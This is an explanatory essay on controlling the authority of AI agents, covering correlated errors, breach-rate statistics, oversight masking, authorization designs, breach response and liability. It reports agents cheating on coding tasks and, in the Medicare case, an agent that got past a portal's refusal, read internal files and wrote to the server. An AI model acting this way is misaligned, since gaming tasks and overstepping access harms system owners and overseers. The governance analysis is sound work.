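Most of this evidence concerns people, so the ideas are better treated as hypotheses about AI agents than as findings. They also conflict with Kolt's critique less than they might seem to, because span of control and contingency theory are about who checks what, which doesn't depend on the agent wanting anything. Tomašev and colleagues think that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda.

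Transaction costs may even be a reason not to use an agent. Tomašev and colleagues point out that when mistakes are very costly, an AI agent could cost so much to monitor closely that a person would be cheaper. If the purchasing agent saves $200 on a contract but a lawyer has to spend an hour checking its work, the company may gain nothing over giving the contract to a clerk.

### Ten copies are not ten employees

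A confusing email might mislead one purchasing clerk while another spots the problem, because clerks have different habits and experience. But agents built on the same model, with the same prompt, are likely to misread it in the same way. In the coding tasks, Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 of its runs. A company that used ten copies of it for that work would have finished faster, but the extra copies would not have provided an independent check.

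Suppose each worker has a 10 percent chance of misreading a particular email and ordering $480 of letterhead with the old address. Ten independent clerks would place one wrong order on average, and the chance of all ten doing so is one in ten billion. Ten copies of an agent that always make the same choice would also place one wrong order on average, but there is a 10 percent chance that all ten order the letterhead and the company spends $4,800. This is another reason for agents to share one spending limit.

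Real copies fall between these extremes, because models choose their words with some randomness and each agent receives different material. If *r* is the correlation between the errors of any two workers, then averaging the work of *n* of them is about as informative as averaging this many independent ones:

*n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)*

In AuthorizationBench's repeated runs, failures clustered in particular combinations of agent and task. Fitting a beta-binomial model to those results gives a rough estimate of about 0.6 for *r*, which makes ten copies equivalent to about 1.6 independent workers. Some of the correlation comes from tasks that human clerks would also find hard, so this estimate probably exaggerates the difference between copies and people.

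Shared errors also weaken review. If the purchasing agent wrongly treats last month's permission as still valid, a second copy that checks its orders may well make the same mistake. A model from another developer is a better reviewer, though not a fully independent one, since models from five developers cheated on the coding tasks.

One advantage of copies over employees is that when a company corrects a sentence that misled one agent, the correction reaches all ten copies at once.

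### What happens when managers call an agent an employee

Some companies present their AI agents as digital employees, with names and places on the organization chart. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* summarizes a study of more than 1,200 managers. Matthew Kropp and three colleagues at the consulting firm's research institute conducted the study and described it in Harvard Business Review. When they framed AI as an employee, managers identified 18 percent fewer errors. Accountability assigned to individuals for errors fell by 9 percentage points, and accountability assigned to the AI rose by 8.

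BCG's summary leaves out how the researchers assigned managers to the different framings and how many errors managers found without the employee label. That baseline matters because 18 percent is a relative figure. The label would reduce the share of errors caught to about 74 percent if managers normally caught 90 percent, but to about 16 percent if they normally caught 20 percent.

The direction of the effect is plausible, because a manager who thinks of the purchasing agent as a colleague may expect it to notice its own mistakes and so read its orders less carefully. The shift in accountability is harder to justify, because the agent can't repay the company for a bad order or suffer for placing it. Kropp and colleagues recommend redesigning work so that human judgment accompanies the AI's output. A company can still give its agent a written job description, a spending limit and regular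 audits without calling it an employee, as long as a named person remains responsible for checking its orders.

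## When should authority change, and who answers for a breach?

Suppose the office purchasing agent has placed orders for three months without exceeding its authority. The company may now want to raise the $500 limit or stop approving new vendors by hand. Whether the agent's record justifies either change depends mostly on how many tasks it covers and how closely anyone checked them.

### How much a clean record shows

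If the agent exceeds its authority in a share *p* of its tasks, and each task is independent of the others, the chance of *n* tasks without a breach is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. The company doesn't know *p*, but it can work out the highest value at which so clean a record would still have a 5 percent chance of occurring. This is the 95 percent upper bound on the breach rate:

*1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean tasks, the bound is 1 percent.

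| Clean tasks in a row | Upper bound on the breach rate | Chance that an agent with a 19.2% breach rate does as well | Chance that an agent with a 1% breach rate does as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 12% | 90% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 0.2% | 74% |
| 100 | 3% | Practically none | 37% |
| 300 | 1% | Practically none | 5% |

Completing ten tasks without overstepping is very weak evidence that an agent will stay within its authority. An agent that oversteps at the average rate in AuthorizationBench would still complete ten in a row without doing so about one time in eight.

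A single breach raises the upper bound on the breach rate to about 4.7/*n*, so the company would need about 474 tasks instead of 300 to support a bound of 1 percent. It must not restart the count after each breach, because an agent with a true breach rate of 1 percent would then eventually complete 300 clean tasks by luck and get wider authority.

How long a record the company should require depends on what a breach could cost. Suppose a breach loses at most *L* dollars, and the company will accept an average loss of *c* dollars a task. It then needs:

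*n ≥ 3L/c*

With a tolerance of $5, a possible loss of $500 requires 300 clean tasks, and a possible loss of $2,000 requires 1,200. If the agent could destroy a database worth $1 million, the company would need 600,000 clean tasks, and few companies will ever have a record that long. For actions like this, the company should keep the agent's access narrow however well the agent has behaved.

A company needs less evidence to narrow an agent's authority than to widen it. An agent with a true breach rate of 1 percent has an 18 percent chance of at least one breach in its first 20 tasks, so one early breach doesn't prove that the agent is unreliable. But the company can still cut the limit to $200 while it investigates, because the worst result is usually some extra work for a manager, and the company can restore the limit later.

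### When corrections hide errors

The bound assumes that every breach would have been noticed. If reviewers notice only a share *d* of breaches, the bound becomes 3/(*d* × *n*). At auto mode's detection rate of 83 percent, the bound for 300 tasks with no detected breaches is 1.2 percent. If the company audits only 30 of the 300 orders, *n* is 30 and the bound is about 10 percent.

Controls can also make an agent look better than it is. If the gateway refuses every order above $500, no completed order will exceed $500, which shows only that the gateway works. To learn about the agent, the company has to count every order the agent attempted, including those the gateway refused or a manager changed.

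Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this problem masking. If an agent gets a share *s* of its tasks right, and a reviewer fixes a share *c* of its errors, the share of results that are right after review is:

*s + (1 − s) × c*

In Azevedo's example, the agent is right about 67 percent of the time and the reviewer fixes 70 percent of its errors, so 90 percent of the final results are right. Removing the reviewer would raise the error rate from 10 to 33 percent, but a manager who sees only the final results might conclude that the agent no longer needs one. Azevedo therefore wants an agent's authority to depend only on its results before review.

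The same arithmetic shows how far a company can cut back its reviews. If an agent is right 55 percent of the time, the company needs 80 percent accuracy, and a reviewer catches 65 percent of the errors in the work they see, the reviewer must check about 85 percent of the agent's work. These conclusions follow directly from the assumptions. Azevedo's broader theory of how to spread oversight across tasks has weaker support, mainly from simulations and one partly reconstructed workflow.

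### What voids the record

The 300 tasks also have to be different enough to count separately. If they are 30 jobs done ten times each, an agent that always handles the same job the same way has passed only 30 tests, which again puts the bound at about 10 percent. Failures in AuthorizationBench clustered by task, so for most agents the right figure would be between 1 and 10 percent.

A record also applies only to the agent that earned it. A new model version is in effect a new agent, even if it uses the old one's login. Even a new harness can matter, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol in AuthorizationBench. New tools give an agent new ways to exceed its authority. If the purchasing agent gains the power to issue refunds, its 300 clean orders are almost no evidence of how it will handle them.

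A change in the mix of tasks can be harder to notice, because the agent stays the same. Suppose 290 of the 300 clean tasks were routine reorders and 10 were purchases for conferences. The bound for conference purchases alone is 26 percent. This hardly matters while conferences are rare, but it will matter if the company starts holding one every month.

After each update, the company can test the new version of the agent in a sandbox on saved tasks, including ones that caused trouble, instead of waiting another three months. The saved tasks won't cover new tools, so the company should set narrow limits on the agent's use of them at first and build a separate record for them.

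### Tying authority to current evidence

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes software that keeps reassessing whether the evidence still justifies an agent's authority.

1. The principal sets a ceiling that the agent's authority can never exceed.
2. The system stores evidence about the agent, such as test results, along with the conditions under which each result holds.
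3. It sets aside evidence that has expired or doesn't apply to present conditions.
4. A policy turns what the remaining evidence supports into the agent's current authority, which can be anything up to the ceiling.
5. Whenever that authority changes, a version number goes up. The component that carries out actions then rejects any action approved under an older number.

Shajari gives the example of a trading agent tested on the assumption that certain market conditions would hold. After a severe disruption, the agent, its tools and its login are the same, but the test results no longer apply. The system might then reduce the size of the agent's trades, require a person to approve each one, or limit the agent to making recommendations. The agent can regain its earlier authority when new evidence justifies it.

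The version number lets the system stop actions that it approved under an old limit but hasn't yet carried out. Suppose the system approves a trade under version 41 and queues it. Before the trade goes out, new evidence reduces the agent's limit and the version becomes 42. Shajari's system then rejects the queued trade and, if anyone still wants it, assesses it again under the new limit. A system that treated the first approval as final would still send the trade.

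Shajari tested the design with controlled scenarios in which a trading agent dealt with a simulated broker. The software narrowed and restored authority and rejected outdated actions before they reached the broker. Shajari does not claim that this would prevent harmful behavior in other fields. The design also depends on somebody recording the right conditions. If the company tested its purchasing agent only on a vendor's old website and nobody noted this, the system would still treat the result as good evidence after the vendor redesigned the site.

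*Governing Delegated Authority in Agentic AI* (Buiting, 2026) focuses more on how an organization decides what an agent may do. This University of Groningen thesis includes a case study of the IT company CGI in the Netherlands. It proposes a Delegation Governance Architecture with four functions: setting the outer boundary of the agent's authority, deciding what to delegate within it, choosing how to monitor and enforce the limits, and revising the decision over time. A document with numbered versions records each decision, so a manager could find out what the purchasing agent was allowed to do in March and why the company changed this in June.

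Buiting applied the architecture on paper to an existing deployment and asked practitioners to assess it, and six completed a questionnaire. The results suggest that the architecture is coherent but needs organizational groundwork that companies have often only partly done. Nobody has yet tested whether either proposal makes agents exceed their authority less often.

### Responding to a breach

Suppose an audit finds that the purchasing agent ordered $450 of toner from an unapproved vendor and sent that vendor a competitor's confidential price list. The company should respond roughly in this order.

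1. Stop the agent, along with its sub-agents and any orders in the queue. If a step would do damage half finished, complete or cancel it first.
2. Revoke its credentials. This also cuts off any copies of the agent that nobody has found yet.
3. Preserve the records before anyone repairs anything. These include the logs, the agent's instructions and memory, its permissions at the time, and the model version.
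4. Reverse what can be reversed. The vendor may accept a cancellation of the toner, but nobody can recall the price list.
5. Notify those affected. The vendor whose prices leaked may want to change its quotes, and it can do so before the company has a full explanation.
6. Narrow the agent's scope before restarting it, for example by removing its ability to send attachments outside the company.
7. Retrain or withdraw the model if the problem lies there. Most companies will have to leave retraining to the developer, report the breach to it, and correct the prompt or switch to another model.

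Reversing a transaction may require the other side's consent. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), trading software on a cryptocurrency exchange made trades at about 250 times the market rate after a failure on the exchange's side. The exchange canceled the trades, which Singapore's Court of Appeal held was a breach of contract.

Somebody also needs the power to take these steps at short notice. The Australian Signals Directorate's non-binding guidance, *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks*, recommends appointing a named executive who is accountable for the risks of the organization's own use of AI.

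### The Medicare portal breach

A 2026 breach in Australia tested much of this sequence. OpenAI was the principal, operator and developer of the agent involved. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards on OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get nonpublic data from one government agency. It then turned to a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system.

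The portal normally gives researchers aggregate statistics. When the portal refused the agent certain information, the agent got in anyway. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that ministers initially described the agent's contact with three other government sites as normal use of public information.

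OpenAI said its models had taken actions it did not intend. Even if it had intended them, it could not have authorized the access, because a principal can't grant permission to enter somebody else's system.

| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
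| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| September 24 | The government announces it | 97 |
| October 6 | OpenAI apologizes at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |
| November 10 | The government accepts 18 recommendations from a review | 144 |

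The first two steps in the sequence could do little here. OpenAI discovered the breach in a retrospective review after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. By then, stopping the agent could no longer limit the damage, and the agent had no Medicare login to revoke. Preserving records went better, since OpenAI still had transcripts to review and offered supporting evidence to the agency.

Notifying Services Australia was the most urgent step, because only it could repair the portal. OpenAI waited at least 29 days after documenting the breach, then wrote to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message about 36 hours later, in a daily check. The government was also slow, taking nine days to inform the prime minister's office, but this was a small part of the total delay. The government's own systems had also failed to detect the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese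 said that the investigation would examine why (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)). For 83 days, the portal had a weakness that OpenAI's agent had found and Services Australia apparently didn't know about.

At the October hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI now intends to notify those affected even before it fully understands an incident. OpenAI had also begun monitoring models in real time during training, with an alarm for unintended use of the internet. Kwon said this let OpenAI report a later breach to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. That is far better than 83 days, but the new precautions had not stopped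 the agents from getting in.

OpenAI was also reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025 for other breaches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. CTech reports that the company had acknowledged that no established standard governs what developers should disclose about their models' unintended behavior.

Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes a recommendation that the Australian government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting." Another was to explore legal protections for developers who disclose incidents and near misses. The government accepted all 18 recommendations and plans a new regulator and legislation in 2027. It has not published the full review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

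The two recommendations belong together. OpenAI's own search uncovered the Medicare breach, and a developer that expects punishment for whatever it finds has a reason not to search. A law could heavily penalize late reports while limiting how the government may use prompt ones.

### A model withheld before release

Withdrawing a model is easiest before anyone depends on it. Știrile ProTV reports in *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* that OpenAI postponed a new model over safety concerns a few days after the Medicare breach became public. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), identifies the model as GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope.

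OpenAI could instead have released the model and left its customers to control it with their own gateways and approval prompts. A developer also has reason to demand a much longer record without breaches than any one customer would. A breach rate of 0.01 percent would be excellent for an office purchasing agent, but a model that carried out ten million tasks a day across all users would commit 1,000 breaches a day at that rate. The developer would need 30,000 independent tests without a breach to support a rate that low.

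### Who can be held liable?

An AI agent has no money to pay damages, so anyone it harms has to sue a person or a company. A comment in the Restatement (Third) of Agency treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction in ways nobody anticipated.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal similarly held the airline liable for what its website chatbot told a customer. The chatbot had wrongly said that he could apply for a bereavement discount after booking his flight. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. The case concerned about C$800, and the decision doesn't bind other courts, but a higher court seems unlikely to accept Air Canada's argument.

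If the purchasing agent harms somebody, that person could bring two kinds of claim against the company. The first is negligent supervision. Under the Restatement, a principal is liable for harm caused by its own carelessness in choosing, training or supervising an agent. If courts apply the same idea to software, they will probably ask what the company knew and what it could reasonably have done. The company would have a good defense if it had tested the agent, limited its access and audited its orders, but a weak one if it had ignored repeated alerts or given the agent access to the payroll file for no reason.

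The second is vicarious liability, which makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, however careful the employer was. An employer can be liable even for conduct it has forbidden. In *Limpus v. London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus company had told its drivers not to obstruct rival buses. One driver did so anyway and caused a crash, and an English court held the company liable because he was doing his job, although in a prohibited way. If this rule applied to AI agents, a $500 limit in the prompt would not protect the company from claims by outsiders.

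Employers usually escape vicarious liability when an employee was acting for personal purposes. That exception would be hard to apply to an AI agent, which generally exceeds its authority while trying to complete its task. Vicarious liability could therefore be broader for AI agents than for employees.

So far this extension is a scholarly proposal. Anat Lior argued in 2020 that courts should treat AI systems like employees for this purpose and hold the people behind them strictly liable. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) describe AI systems as risky agents without intentions. They propose that the law judge the people who design and use these systems by objective standards, such as reasonable care.

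Other rules apply to particular uses or parties, and some are not yet in force.

| Rule | Who it affects | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A defendant can't avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously | Developers and users in California | In force since January 2026; other defenses remain |
| A software vendor can count as the agent of employers who use it to screen applicants | Developers of hiring software in the US | A federal court let this claim proceed in *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), without deciding whether the vendor was liable |
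| A producer pays for harm from defective software, without proof of negligence | Developers selling in the EU | Covers products sold from December 2026, but only harm to individuals |
| A deployer must assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs | Users of "high-risk" AI systems in the EU | Enacted, but not yet in effect |
| A company commits a crime if it fails to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by its model | Developers in Australia | Only an option for the government to consider |

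Few of these rules would help with the leaked price list. The EU's product rules don't cover a business's commercial losses, and an agent that buys office supplies is unlikely to count as high-risk. The vendor whose prices leaked would probably sue the purchasing company, which had promised to keep them confidential. Whether the company could recover the money from the agent's operator or developer would depend largely on their contracts, which it should negotiate before the agent starts work.

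The Medicare breach raised the question of criminal liability. The Australian Federal Police said it had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had broken no law.

Crimes such as hacking usually require intent, which is hard to prove when a company's software does something nobody at the company wanted. Under the proposed "failure to prevent" offense, liability would instead depend on whether the developer took reasonable steps. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said people should never be able to argue that they didn't know the computer was dangerous.

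The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants AI company leaders to be criminally liable, because he thinks it is almost impossible to fine such wealthy companies enough. Personal liability might well get executives' attention, but research on deterrence suggests that the likelihood of detection matters more than the size of the penalty. The government had not detected the Medicare breach before OpenAI's email arrived.
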